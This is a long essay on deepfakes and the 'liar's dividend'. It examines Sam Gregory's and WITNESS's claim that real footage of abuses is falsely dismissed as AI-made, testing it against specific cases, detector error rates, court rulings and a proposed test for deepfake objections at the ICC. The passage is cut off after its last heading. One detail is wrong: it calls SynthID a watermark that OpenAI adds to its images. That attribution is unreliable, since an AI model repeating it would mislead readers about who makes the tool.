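# Sam Gregory on the liar's dividend and the denial of real evidence

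## Gregory's argument and where it comes from

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate and technologist who until August 2026 led WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document abuses and defend their rights. He argues that deepfakes, which are realistic but fake recordings and images made with AI, do harm even where nobody has made one. Once the public knows that AI can produce a convincing video, if a bystander films an official beating a prisoner, the official can claim that the video is AI, and some viewers will believe it. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2018. Gregory applied their idea, usually under the name "plausible deniability", to the people who film abuses.

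Gregory joined WITNESS in 2000 and worked there through the rise of social media, phone filming and livestreaming, and generative AI, as WITNESS recounted when it announced his departure. He was executive director for his last three and a half years there and stepped down on 28 August 2026. In 2018 he launched "Prepare, Don't Panic", one of the first civil society efforts on deepfakes. He also co-chaired a taskforce on threats and harms within the C2PA, the coalition behind a technical standard for attaching signed records of origin and editing to media files. According to his Tech Policy Press biography, *Sam Gregory*, he is now a visiting scholar at American University and sits on the board of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian. In September 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee, in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, and on 8 November to a House subcommittee.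 His evidence comes from consultations with journalists and activists and from the disputed recordings that people send to WITNESS.

The word "deepfake" originally referred to face swaps. Around 2017, people started using machine learning to put celebrities' faces, mostly women's, onto the bodies in pornographic videos. Many of these videos were made with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fakes and the other tries to detect them, so that the fakes keep improving. The word has since spread to other techniques. In his House testimony, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, Gregory (2023) applied it to any use of AI to create or manipulate realistic images, video or audio, in whole or in part. A "shallowfake", which needs no AI, is a real clip from one place or date presented as coming from another. Journalists and rights defenders were used to shallowfakes,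 and to people who dismissed their genuine footage, well before deepfakes arrived.

### The liar's dividend

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2018) introduced the term "liar's dividend" at the end of a long list of harms in *Deep Fakes*, a California Law Review article. Most of those harms come from forgeries that people believe, such as a fake recording that sways an election or sets off a riot. Chesney and Citron treat the liar's dividend as a different kind of harm, because the liar denies that real evidence is genuine.

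They describe two ways a guilty person can profit. One is to forge a recording that contradicts the accusation, which is risky if the other side has someone with the skill to expose it. The other requires no forgery and is the basis of Gregory's argument. First, forgeries become so good that ordinary viewers cannot tell them from real recordings. Then the public learns this from news reports and warnings. Finally, someone incriminated by a genuine recording calls it a deepfake, and an audience that has learned to doubt recordings considers a denial it would once have dismissed.

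The logic is easiest to understand in terms of probability, though Chesney and Citron do not put it that way. A recording is strong evidence because it would almost certainly not exist if the accused were innocent. Once viewers think that anybody could have forged it, they can imagine it existing even if the accused were innocent, so it becomes weaker evidence. This can happen without anyone forging anything, because only the viewers' belief about forgery in general has to change.

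Chesney and Citron write that the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, since a sceptical audience can doubt authentic recordings as easily as doctored ones. Education would shrink the dividend if it taught viewers to tell real from forged, but it enlarges the dividend when it only makes them more suspicious. Gregory thinks viewers cannot learn to tell the difference by eye. He told the House that advice to count fingers or watch for blinking picks out temporary failings of particular tools. In a TED talk the same month, *When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?*, Gregory (2023) told his audience that any tip they knew was already out of date.

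Chesney and Citron were forecasting when they asked readers to imagine the guilty person's denial. They supported the forecast with existing trends: distrust of the news media, the habit of answering damaging reports with the words "fake news", and people's readiness to accept whatever suits them. The forecast relies heavily on the last of these, because a denial can give supporters of the accused an excuse to keep their existing beliefs even if they don't find it likely. Chesney and Citron expected authoritarian leaders to benefit, because when truth becomes a matter of opinion, power goes to those whose opinions are most prominent.

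Gregory's version differs from theirs in two respects. It centres on the witness whom people stop believing rather than the liar who escapes. In a Carnegie Council interview of early 2024, he described the basic problem as how a rights defender in Myanmar or a journalist in Brazil who films something "is trusted when they share that". His version also gives the audience a larger part. In the TED talk, he spoke of a world in which people use the idea of AI to "plausibly deny things you want to ignore". This kind of denial can happen without a liar if viewers would rather not accept what they see.

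### Why Gregory opposed alarm

By 2018, Gregory had concluded that if a general fear of deepfakes feeds the liar's dividend, people who spread that fear are helping the deniers. Headlines that year predicted that deepfakes would shape elections, which he thought the technology could not yet do. He told the Carnegie Council that "Prepare, Don't Panic" was an explicit reply to those headlines, partly because people were already using the panic against true accounts by journalists. He thought the fear would also benefit governments that could cite deepfakes as grounds for restricting speech. In his House testimony, he pointed to rules China had proposed as an example.

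For the preparation half of the slogan, WITNESS held meetings in Brazil, South Africa and Asia. Its staff explained what synthetic media could now do and asked journalists and activists, who knew how their own governments and media behaved, what they needed. Gregory wanted investment in detection and in provenance, meaning records of how someone captured, made and edited a file. He also wanted public education without hype.

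That last demand raises Chesney and Citron's paradox, and Gregory responds by being specific about what AI can do. "AI is not magic pixie dust," he told the Carnegie Council; it can do some things and not others. If someone worried that an audio clip was synthetic, he would take them seriously, because cloning a voice had become easy. If someone claimed that a politician's face had replaced another in yesterday's footage of a riot, he would call that unlikely, because the tools could not do it. An audience that knew what the tools could and could not do would be harder to fool with a false denial.

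Such advice goes out of date quickly. Less than two years later, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, by Gregory's colleagues Wojciak and anlen (2025), described a sharp rise in suspected AI videos after the release of Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, which generate longer, coherent scenes with matching sound. They wrote that doubt had become the default. As the tools improve, an honest expert can rule out fewer things as impossible, so Gregory's message becomes less reassuring and more worrying. His own publicity is also exposed to the paradox. TED's page for his talk, which tells viewers that it is getting easier to call a real recording fake, shows more than 760,000 views. He cites no measurement of whether audiences remember the careful distinction or only the fear.

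### How his view changed

When Gregory began working on deepfakes in 2017, he said in the TED talk, people were overhyping the threat to trust in information, and "the big harm, in reality, was falsified sexual images". In the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019), he still said that most deepfakes were of this kind. But he had also noticed a clear trend of people using "it's a deepfake" as an excuse, and he thought false claims about real videos were as likely to cause trouble as deepfakes themselves. He remained sceptical about the danger to elections for longer, and by his own account was still telling people in 2022 to stop hyping it.

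Advances in synthetic audio did much to change his assessment. By the end of 2023, free or very cheap tools could imitate a voice from a minute of recording or less, and fake audio of politicians had circulated in Slovakia and the United Kingdom. These advances also made it more credible to deny real recordings. Gregory told the House that several of WITNESS's recent cases involved audio, where the claim that real content came from AI was now "a plausible excuse, not a hypothetical". In the same testimony, he said that incidents of the liar's dividend "are the most prevalent" in WITNESS's work on deepfake claims. A few months later, he told the Carnegie Council that they were "maybe the majority of the cases" reaching the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, the WITNESS service that passes disputed recordings to volunteer forensics experts. He was careful not to blame AI for too much, adding that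 powerful people who lie do not need a deepfake.

Gregory has kept to the theme in his public work since then. In 2025 he gave the Gruber Distinguished Lecture in International Justice at Yale Law School. WITNESS's profile, *Sam Gregory*, lists it under a title that begins "Fortifying Truth, Trust and Evidence". That December, Wojciak and anlen wrote that mislabelling of authentic content as AI was rising even faster than AI manipulation, though they gave no counts. When he announced his departure in 2026, Gregory named "the fight for reality in the age of AI" among the questions that would define the coming decade.

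### What the casework can support

"Most prevalent" and "maybe the majority" are impressions of one organisation's caseload. In May 2026, WITNESS (2026) gave a figure in a public comment to the Oversight Board, the body that reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta. In the comment, which was about AI in elections, WITNESS drew on more than three years of the Rapid Response Force's work and reported that about one-third of the cases submitted for analysis involved authentic media falsely labelled as AI.

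One-third is well short of a majority, though it could still be the largest single group if the rest divide among AI fakes, ordinary edits and clips that the experts could not settle. WITNESS did not publish the other shares. It attributes the false labels to "political actors or confused audiences", and its two examples are a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate who disowned a genuine recording of his own speech and internet users who took a real video of Benjamin Netanyahu for a deepfake. The strategic denial that Chesney and Citron described therefore accounts for less than the full third, unless all the confused viewers were repeating politicians' lies.

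The three statements may describe different periods. But if false labels made up more than half of the early cases and a third of the total, they must have made up less than a third of the later ones. That is hard to reconcile with Wojciak and anlen's report of a surge, unless they meant the wider internet rather than the caseload. A simpler explanation is that Gregory was speaking loosely about small numbers. In a caseload of 36, for example, the difference between a third and a half is six clips. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that in the 2023 pilot, about 40 experts analysed "dozens" of clips and the force chose six high-impact cases for deeper study.

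The caseload is also not a random sample. Journalists, fact-checkers and rights groups decide what to send, and they send recordings that somebody disputes. A local newsroom that can quickly expose a crude fake has little reason to send it to the experts, which raises the proportion of genuine recordings among the clips they receive. Other biases lower that proportion. Many people whose real footage is falsely denied have never heard of WITNESS or cannot reach it, a lack of access that Gregory calls the "detection equity gap". And because it is far harder to build a positive case that a recording is authentic, as Wojciak and anlen note, some genuine clips probably remain among the unresolved ones. The net effect of these biases is unknown. The one-third figure is the chance that a disputed clip received by WITNESS turns out to be real. The rate at which people deny genuine recordings could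 be much higher or much lower, and whether such denials persuade anyone is a separate question, which researchers have tested by experiment.

The casework is least informative about sexual deepfakes, because the Rapid Response Force takes claims about elections and other political and human rights matters. A girl whose classmates have made a fake nude image of her does not need a forensics expert to tell her it is fake, so her case would seldom be counted. Yet such cases are common. Gregory cited an estimate in his House testimony that 2023 would produce more deepfake sexual videos than all earlier years combined, even counting only those on public sharing sites. When he called the liar's dividend "the most prevalent", he was comparing it with the other disputes that come to WITNESS.

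The only clear ranking of harms in these statements is Gregory's remark about 2017, which puts sexual imagery first. He immediately added that this problem "keeps growing", and presented denial as an additional danger. Citing him for the view that denial is now the worst harm deepfakes do would therefore be a mistake. WITNESS's comment of 2026 doesn't rank the two harms either. It reports both the false labels and a finding by the American Sunlight Project that one in six US congresswomen had been the target of sexual deepfakes.

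## How a real recording comes to be doubted, and the cases Gregory cites

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the ruling party's candidate for vice-president, promised small-scale miners that the government would return all the excavators it had seized. Illegal mining has devastated Ghana's forests and rivers. A video of the promise went viral within minutes, and his campaign team said it was doctored. According to Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), a WITNESS programme manager and a Ghanaian news editor, journalists compared several uploads filmed from different angles and heard the same words in each. The broadcaster GHOne asked two sign language interpreters about the signing on stage and got two different readings. The newsrooms had no tools for forensic analysis, so they turned to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Four expert teams examined the video, and none found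 evidence of AI manipulation. The campaign did not respond.

It took four teams of specialists to rebut a denial made in a single statement. Gregory had called for such a service in WITNESS's *Deepfake detection skills tools access* (2021), after local journalists in Myanmar had no quick way to get a disputed video to an expert. WITNESS launched the Force in March 2023. Its volunteers include university researchers and detection companies, and WITNESS turns their findings into an explanation that newsrooms can publish, which also covers the limits of the tools. WITNESS has since set up a separate force in Brazil for the October 2026 election.

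Experts often cannot say whether a recording is real. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, which summarises its 2025 benchmark for detection tools, reported that some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases analysed. In a third of cases the experts turned to other methods, such as checking metadata or tracing the accounts that had spread the file. An inconclusive result helps a liar almost as much as a finding of forgery, because the accusation against them then rests on a recording that the experts would not vouch for.

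### What weakens the analysis

A detector is usually a machine-learning model that has learned the statistical differences between large sets of synthetic and genuine recordings. It works best on recordings like those it learned from. Few disputed recordings resemble the easy case in WITNESS's full report on the benchmark (2025), where a person speaks directly to the camera with clear audio and no background noise.

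Poor quality and heavy compression were the experts' most common complaint, raised in 39% of cases. Social media platforms shrink files by discarding fine detail, which often contains the traces of a generator. Each re-upload loses more. In June 2025 the Force received a clip of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran that somebody had made by filming a monitor playing CCTV footage. Wojciak and anlen explain that each re-upload or re-recording strips out metadata and hides the patterns that detectors look for. Many detectors also analyse faces, so they are little help with a picture of an explosion.

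In audio, which made up 64% of the Force's cases, background noise and overlapping voices mask the traces of synthesis. Some tools had not been trained on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish or Libyan Arabic dialects, and an expert who doesn't speak the language cannot easily tell when a tool has made a mistake. Analysts can partly overcome these problems by comparing the disputed voice with authentic samples. One team, examining an alleged recording of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, cloned his voice and compared the clone with the recording. These comparisons require authentic samples, and Wojciak and anlen note that less prominent public figures leave fewer of them. A prison guard, whose voice might be crucial in a recording of abuse, may have left none.

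An AI detector addresses only whether AI made a recording. If it finds no trace of AI, the recording could still be the work of an impersonator or an editor who spliced real sentences together. When a leaked call appeared to show a Georgian clergyman, Dorote Yurashvili, withdrawing his support for protests, fact-checkers asked the Force whether AI had made it, whether it was authentic, and whether the speaker was Yurashvili.

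### The three clips in the TED talk

Gregory told his TED audience in 2023 about three audio clips, from Sudan, West Africa and India, that people claimed were deepfakes. Experts had the most success with the Sudanese clip. In May 2023, a month into the war between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Twitter account belonging to the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, posted a recording of his voice. Many Sudanese believed he was dead and suspected the recording was made with AI. WITNESS's case report, *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo Audio Clip* (2023), describes how the company DeepMedia cut the audio into overlapping two-second pieces and ran them through its detector. DeepMedia had trained the detector on more than a million synthetic samples and two million genuine ones, in over 15 languages including Arabic. The detector rated the clip authentic with 98% confidence.

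Gregory said this proved the clip authentic "almost without a shadow of a doubt". But according to the case report, DeepMedia concluded only that AI was unlikely to have generated the audio, and its analysis did not cover splicing. Another company, Medex Forensics, had found stretches of pure digital silence that suggested "careful editing at least". The experts therefore had good evidence against a voice clone, but weaker evidence that the recording was a single, unedited statement.

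Gregory did not identify the West African clip. He said only that the experts reached no conclusion because the audio came from Twitter and had background noise. It was probably a leaked call from Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, since WITNESS describes an inconclusive Nigerian case with the same problems and cites a post by the news site People's Gazette. The site had published a call in which a voice like the candidate Peter Obi's asked another man, supposedly Bishop David Oyedepo, to canvass for Christian votes. BusinessDay reported that Obi denied the call was real, that his party called it a deepfake, that his lawyers were suing the site, and that the audio had more than ten million views.

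Others were more certain than WITNESS's experts, but they disagreed with each other. ICIR's *Obi's camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* reported that a free detector found no alteration, while Dubawa's *The growing threat of audio deepfakes and why it's difficult to fact-check* counted the call among the claims that fact-checkers had debunked. If Dubawa is right, Obi's denial was true and the case is not an example of the liar's dividend.

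The Indian case is the best documented, because the journalist Nilesh Christopher took it to the Force and published the results in Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording in which a voice resembling that of the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, accused members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called it "machine-generated", pointed to AI songs that imitated the musicians Drake and The Weeknd, and told people never to trust audio without an attributable source. Days later Annamalai released a clearer 56-second clip in which the voice criticised Thiagarajan's party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan disowned that too. The South First's *Desperate attempt by blackmail gang, says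 PTR, deems new audio a deepfake* reported that he also offered his own technical analyses.

Three teams tested both clips. Researchers at the University of Naples gathered 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speech from three YouTube videos and measured how much the voice in each clip differed from it. They judged the second clip authentic throughout, and the other two teams agreed. In the first clip, the Naples team found that the voice matched in the opening segment and then differed more and more, which they thought noise might explain. Of the other two teams, DeepMedia could not decide whether the first clip was real, and the company Reality Defender called it "very likely fake".

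Gregory told his audience that the experts had found the audio "at least was partially real", despite the politician's claims that it was all AI. That is a fair summary of the two clips together, but it omits which one the experts authenticated. They agreed that the clip that embarrassed Thiagarajan was authentic. The clip alleging corruption remained in doubt, and his denial of it may have been true. If the denial was false, it protected both him and the colleagues he had accused. He was no longer finance minister when the findings came out in July, though Rest of World does not connect this with the clips.

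### Cases from before and after the talk

In the first of Gregory's cases from Myanmar, people doubted a real video even though no official had denied it. As the army seized power in February 2021, a woman filmed herself leading an exercise class while a military convoy drove up behind her on its way to make arrests at parliament. Gregory (2021), in *Authoritarian Regimes Could Exploit Cries of 'Deepfake'*, described how amateur investigators spent days debating whether she had used a green screen.

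The next month a military broadcaster aired a video in which Phyo Min Thein, a detained politician, said he had given gold and cash to Myanmar's ousted leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. His face looked distorted, and people who knew him said the voice was wrong. Viewers ran the video through online detectors. According to Tech Monitor's *How to win the war on deepfakes*, one detector classified it as a deepfake with 98% certainty, another indicated that it wasn't one, and WITNESS's experts could not be sure. Gregory thought it was probably a real recording of a forced confession. He told Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?* that compression explained the visual flaws, so compression, which can also hide a forgery, may have made a real video look fake. He later wrote in MediaCommons' *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset* that it "was a forced confession", dropping the "probably"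 without citing any new forensic finding.

If Gregory is right, the army coerced the speaker into saying false things, and viewers who blamed AI correctly sensed an abuse but misidentified it. Gregory also acknowledged that many people in Myanmar wanted the video to be fake, and that the case only partly fits the liar's dividend. The same article describes a denial by people in power. Shortly before Georgia's 2021 elections, former president Mikheil Saakashvili released videos saying he was back in the country, and senior figures in the ruling party called them deepfakes.

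| Recording | Who doubted it | What experts found | Did a denial help anyone escape accountability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise class, Myanmar, 2021 | Online viewers | No forensic report; Gregory treats it as real | No |
| Confession, Myanmar, 2021 | Online viewers and journalists | No firm verdict; Gregory thinks it real but forced | No; the army used it to support new charges against Suu Kyi |
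| Saakashvili's return, Georgia, 2021 | Senior ruling-party figures | No forensic report; Gregory treats it as real | No; it showed no abuse |
| Dagalo's voice, Sudan, 2023 | People who thought him dead | Probably not AI, possibly edited | No |
| West African clip, 2023 (probably Obi's call) | Probably Obi and his party | No conclusion | Unknown |
| Thiagarajan's clips, India, 2023 | Thiagarajan | Second clip authentic, first disputed | Unclear |

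Gregory's argument centres on powerful people who use AI as an excuse to dismiss footage of abuse, but none of his six detailed examples shows this. The Indian and Georgian cases, and probably the West African one, are political disputes, and the other three began with public suspicion. Politicians' denials are common in the casework, and Agunwa and Cobbinah estimate that false ones made up a third of the cases sent to the Force in 2024.

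Gregory told Rest of World that Myanmar's army had challenged real evidence of human rights violations as fake. The article does not say which evidence, or whether the army blamed AI. In his House testimony, Gregory said that people were blaming AI to discredit genuine material from journalists and rights defenders, but his footnote cites the same Rest of World article, which is mostly about Thiagarajan.

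Confidentiality may explain some of this. Wojciak and anlen mention a human rights group that sent the Force extremely graphic footage, but they don't name the group or the country. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* lists a case study with Human Rights Watch on a video of soldiers disembowelling a body in Burkina Faso, without saying whether anyone had called it fake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the dismissal of real evidence "a standard feature of modern conflict", citing Sudan, Gaza and Iran, but its account of Sudan begins with AI-manipulated propaganda, which is a different problem from the denial of real footage. Gregory's own recent example is Minneapolis, where an AI-enhanced image of federal agents killing a man helped people discredit the authentic footage.

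### What a detector's verdict is worth

A detector can itself cast doubt on a real recording. Suppose 100 clips are disputed, 70 real and 30 fake, and a detector is right 90% of the time on each kind. It correctly flags 27 of the fakes, but it also flags 7 of the real clips, and the people who recorded those now have a forensic result against them. Of the 34 flagged clips, 7 are real, or about 21%, even though the detector is wrong only 10% of the time.

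The result also depends on how many real recordings people dispute. If 90 of the 100 clips were real, the same detector would flag 9 fakes and 9 real clips, so half of its flags would be wrong. False denials therefore make a detector's flags less trustworthy, even if the detector does not change, because they increase the share of real clips among those it checks.

In 2023 Gregory estimated that detection tools would be 85 to 95% effective in the best circumstances. He said that one he tried correctly identified the famous AI picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket, but labelled an Easter bunny he had made with AI as human-made. Detectors also wrongly flag real footage. In 2025 one flagged a video from Georgia, presented as evidence in a legal case against protesters, because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle round a detail. The Force's experts had to explain that these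 were ordinary edits.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether 136 members of the public and four general-purpose AI models could tell real photographs from synthetic ones. The real images were 200 photographs of the sort people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and six image generators produced a counterpart to each. People were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% of the time on the two strongest generators, which is no better than guessing. The AI models never called a real photograph fake, largely because they called nearly everything real. On average, they identified only 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the strongest generators, as synthetic.

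In the hypothetical batch of 100, a model with that record would wrongly flag none of the 70 real items, but it would catch only about 2 of the 30 fakes. It would pass the other 98 as real, and 70 of those (71%) would actually be real. Any given item already had a 70% chance of being real before the test, so a witness who answered a denial with such a result would gain almost nothing. The study used still photographs and general-purpose models, so specialist forensic tools may do better, and results may differ for video or audio.

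### Why better generators make denials more believable

A denial is plausible only if the audience thinks somebody could have made the fake, so as tools improve, people can plausibly deny more kinds of recording. By late 2023 cloning a voice was easy, but Gregory told the House that most people still couldn't make a convincing video of a complex scene. Someone caught on an audio recording could therefore deny it more plausibly than someone filmed in a crowd. In early 2024 he told the Carnegie Council that nobody could yet type a sentence and get a realistic video, which was partly why he thought some claims of fakery were unlikely to be true.

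Experts relied on the same limits to authenticate recordings. In the Ghanaian case, all four teams noted that AI could not yet produce a full-body deepfake from several angles with the lips, sound and hand movements in step. In the Indian case, DeepMedia's chief executive argued that text-to-speech systems would find it extremely difficult to reproduce a southern Indian accent in English so faithfully. Both arguments may have been right at the time, but such arguments soon go out of date. By December 2025, after the release of Veo 3 and Sora 2, the Force had examined an AI-generated video of a news anchor discussing a referendum in Ecuador. The video had intricate camera movements, consistent lighting and believable gestures. Politicians can now disown a video of themselves more plausibly than Opoku Prempeh could.

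Some of the Ghanaian evidence would be harder to discredit, because several people had apparently filmed the speech from different positions and their recordings agreed. A forger would have to match all the recordings and also account for the crowd. But someone who films an abuse alone, on one phone, has no other recording to back up their own.

New voice generators also give people a way to dismiss a forensic finding that a recording is real. DeepMedia acknowledged that the model it used on the Sudanese clip had not been trained on at least seven kinds of voice generator, and a sceptic could always say that one of those had made the recording. One of the seven was Microsoft's VALL-E, which some Nigerians named when they argued that the Obi call was synthetic. In *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) described a growing gap between the sophistication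 of AI deception and analysts' ability to detect it. Some of the Force's teams updated their detectors to cope with noisy audio after receiving cases from Sudan, India and Nigeria, but they had already done their first analysis of the recordings that exposed the weakness.

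## What denial costs human rights documentation and accountability

An official can dismiss one video after another as AI with the same sentence, but the people who hold the videos have to defend each one separately. Dashti (2026) writes in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* that a full forensic answer may require the original file, the device, the platform's records, metadata, a log of everyone who handled the file, specialist software, laboratory work and expert testimony. A prosecutor's office may be able to pay for this, but a local journalist or a victim's family usually can't.

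Documenters have always had to show where and when they shot their footage, and now they may also have to show that it wasn't generated by AI. Investigators protect a file by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and by recording each person who handles it. As Dashti points out, this proves only that the file has not changed since they collected it. If somebody generated the video and then uploaded it, the hash and the log would look the same. A claim that a video is AI-generated is therefore about the time before investigators collected it. The only person who could vouch for the clip then may be the one who filmed it, who may now be dead or in hiding. The investigators then have to find support elsewhere, such as satellite images, weather data or other witnesses.

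A mistake also does more harm to a rights group than to an official. A group that vouches for one fake puts all its genuine footage in doubt, while an official who wrongly calls a genuine clip fake can usually drop the claim.

### Epistemic injustice

Raquel Vazquez Llorente, a lawyer who worked at WITNESS, and Yvonne McDermott Rees, a law professor, described this imbalance in *Truth, Trust, and AI* (Just Security, 2024). They wrote that if documenters must painstakingly prove that every clip is real while the people they accuse can simply call it fake, the result may be a new "epistemic injustice" in which "those with the least power are often the least believed". They added that checking and corroborating footage takes time and money and can be dangerous, and that a small organisation that spends its time defending its credibility has less time for its other work.

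The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers, as when police disbelieve a witness because of his race. Doubt about AI fakes can cause the same kind of wrong without prejudice. If a viewer doubts every video equally, a ministry can answer with original files and hired experts, but a villager can't, so the villager loses. The viewer has done nothing wrong by asking for proof, since some videos are fake. The unfairness comes from how hard it is for the villager to answer, which is a reason to make proof easier to provide rather than to ask for less of it.

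Gregory's work shows that the disbelief is older than AI. In his doctoral thesis, *From Social Media to Deepfakes* (2024), he wrote that civilian witnesses already faced "radical doubt and distrust". In 2019 he told the European Science-Media Hub about groups in Brazil's favelas who expected that the supposed existence of deepfakes would be used to challenge any video they shot of police violence. Their community leaders' reputations had already been attacked with older tools such as Photoshop.

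This history weakens his case in one way, because some of the people who now blame AI would have found another excuse to deny the evidence. But it also strengthens his case, because people whose word counted for little could use phone video to convince listeners who would never have believed them otherwise. If AI makes those listeners doubt video too, the witnesses lose what had helped them overcome the older disbelief.

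### What courts have done so far

Dismissing real recordings as deepfakes has not worked well in court. McDermott Rees leads TRUE, a research project on trust in recordings that ordinary people make. In UKRI's *Can deepfakes undermine justice?*, she warned of plausible deniability in atrocity trials. But she and Vazquez Llorente reported in Just Security that her project had reviewed international and domestic case law and found that lawyers challenge such recordings in many ways but rarely suggest that AI made them.

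Their main exception is *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, at the European Court of Human Rights. A Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, had posted a photograph of himself that helped to place his unit at Pavlovka, from where Russian artillery fired into Ukraine in 2014. Two versions of the photograph existed, and only one showed the number on a tank behind him. Russia said this pointed to manipulation. It also cited a faint halo around Tarasov and suggested that the whole column of tanks might be copies of one vehicle. It later emerged that Tarasov had replaced his profile picture with the version that lacked the number. In November 2022 the court accepted this explanation and held that Russia's talk of "potential" fakery fell well short of showing fabrication. The case is only loosely a deepfake defence, since Russia was alleging ordinary photo editing. The trial of Guy Reffitt over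 the attack on the US Capitol is a closer example. His lawyer suggested that incriminating evidence might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted Reffitt in March 2022.

The best-known example comes from a civil case, a wrongful-death suit against Tesla. In 2023, the plaintiffs wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded claims he had made for the company's Autopilot system. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), his lawyers objected that he was "the subject of many 'deepfake' videos". They did not say that these recordings were fake, and Fortune's *Elon Musk lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety* (2023) reported that Tesla merely refused to rule it out. Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling". In a ruling quoted by Michigan Public (2023), she wrote that it meant a famous man's "public statements are immune" because he is a likely target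 for deepfakes. She ordered Musk to give a three-hour deposition and say which statements were his.

Her order made denial riskier for Musk, who could no longer benefit from the vague possibility that the recordings were fake. He would have to deny under oath that they were real or admit that they were. But judges can do this only when the speaker is alive and within their reach. They also cannot force a defendant in a criminal trial to testify, so a commander on trial for war crimes can stay silent while his lawyers suggest that a recording may be fake.

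### How a failed challenge can still help

Dashti's article is about that situation at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Dashti uses "synthetic doubt" for any objection that a piece of digital evidence may be AI-generated or AI-manipulated. No ICC judges have yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind, but the court relies on the sort of footage that could prompt one. Its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli drew on social media videos of alleged executions.

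Suppose a commander's lawyers claim that somebody cloned his voice in a recording of an unlawful order. Even if the judges eventually reject the claim, it slows the trial and forces the prosecution to pay for experts. The judges may also admit the recording but give it less weight. Outside the courtroom, the commander's supporters can repeat that the evidence is "disputed". Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, compares the liar's dividend to the older "Trojan horse" defence in computer crime, in which the accused blames malicious software for what investigators found on his machine.

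Many objections are legitimate, however. A forgery can fool prosecutors too, and an innocent defendant needs some way to challenge it. The defence may have no expert and no access to the original file. Dashti therefore describes the risks of setting the threshold for an inquiry too low or too high. If every objection triggered a full forensic inquiry, trials would stall and courts would lose genuine evidence. But poorly funded defendants could not challenge anything if judges refused to look into an objection until somebody proved a forgery.

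Judges can't see a lawyer's motives, and a cynical objection may happen to be correct. Dashti's solution is to test how specific the objection is, in three stages:

1. The side that offers the recording gives a basic account of where it came from and how they preserved it, in more detail if the recording is central to the case.
2. The side that objects gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular recording, such as conflicting versions, metadata that contradicts the claimed date, or a detector alert about an identified segment. It is not enough to say that deepfakes exist, that the file has no provenance credential, or that a screenshot shows a bad detector score.
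3. Only then do the judges look more closely. They can order disclosure or expert analysis, ask for corroboration, reduce the recording's weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

Under Dashti's proposal, the accused would have to explain their doubts about a recording, but not prove that it was forged. Dashti argues that this wouldn't reverse the burden of proof, which the ICC's founding treaty forbids. Defendants at the ICC must already give notice if they plan to rely on an alibi, and this doesn't oblige them to prove their innocence. If the judges find the reason for doubt too vague, the defence can still argue that the recording deserves little weight. The prosecution would face the same requirement when it challenged defence evidence, and judges would ask less of a defence team that had no access to the original.

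Russia's point about the two Tarasov photographs would probably pass this test, because it was specific and deserved an explanation, which then settled it. The argument about Musk's fame would fail. The test is weaker against a careful lawyer, because Dashti's list of acceptable reasons includes missing originals and unexplained compression, and much genuine war footage has both after passing through messaging apps and reposts. Judges could tighten the test by asking whether a flaw is more likely in a forgery than in a real clip with the same history. Lost metadata would then count for little, while a voice that changed halfway through a sentence would count for more. But the rule would bind only courts, so officials could still make vague denials at press conferences.

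### Detection for people on the front line

Gregory's remedies aim to reduce the burden of answering a denial or shift it to someone else. One is to close the detection equity gap. Gregory told the House that journalists, rights defenders and election officials still lacked the tools to detect AI media and the skills to use them, and he asked Congress to fund research. WITNESS's 2023 recommendations, *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes*, also called for access to forensic experts when a suspected deepfake could do serious damage.

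The skills matter at least as much as the tools. In the same testimony, Gregory acknowledged that public use of online detectors had increased doubt about real footage and made false denials easier. Funders could worsen this problem if they only handed out more detectors.

Requiring detectors to agree is a simple safeguard. Ali ran 200 AI-generated images and 200 real photographs through four detectors and a check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that OpenAI adds to its images. When one alert was enough to label an image fake, 28% of the real photographs were mislabelled. When two methods had to agree, only 2% were, and the combination still caught 91.5% of the AI images. In the earlier hypothetical batch of 70 real items and 30 fakes, an image that passed this test would be about 96% likely to be real, up from 70%, which would help answer a denial. But the real photographs were Flickr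 uploads from 2014 or earlier, and the fakes all came from one generator, so the results can't be assumed to hold for a compressed night-time video of a shooting. Access was a problem even for Ali, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The commercial detector and OpenAI's checker both limited queries, and testing the 400 images took about four days.

### Filming and archiving with denial in mind

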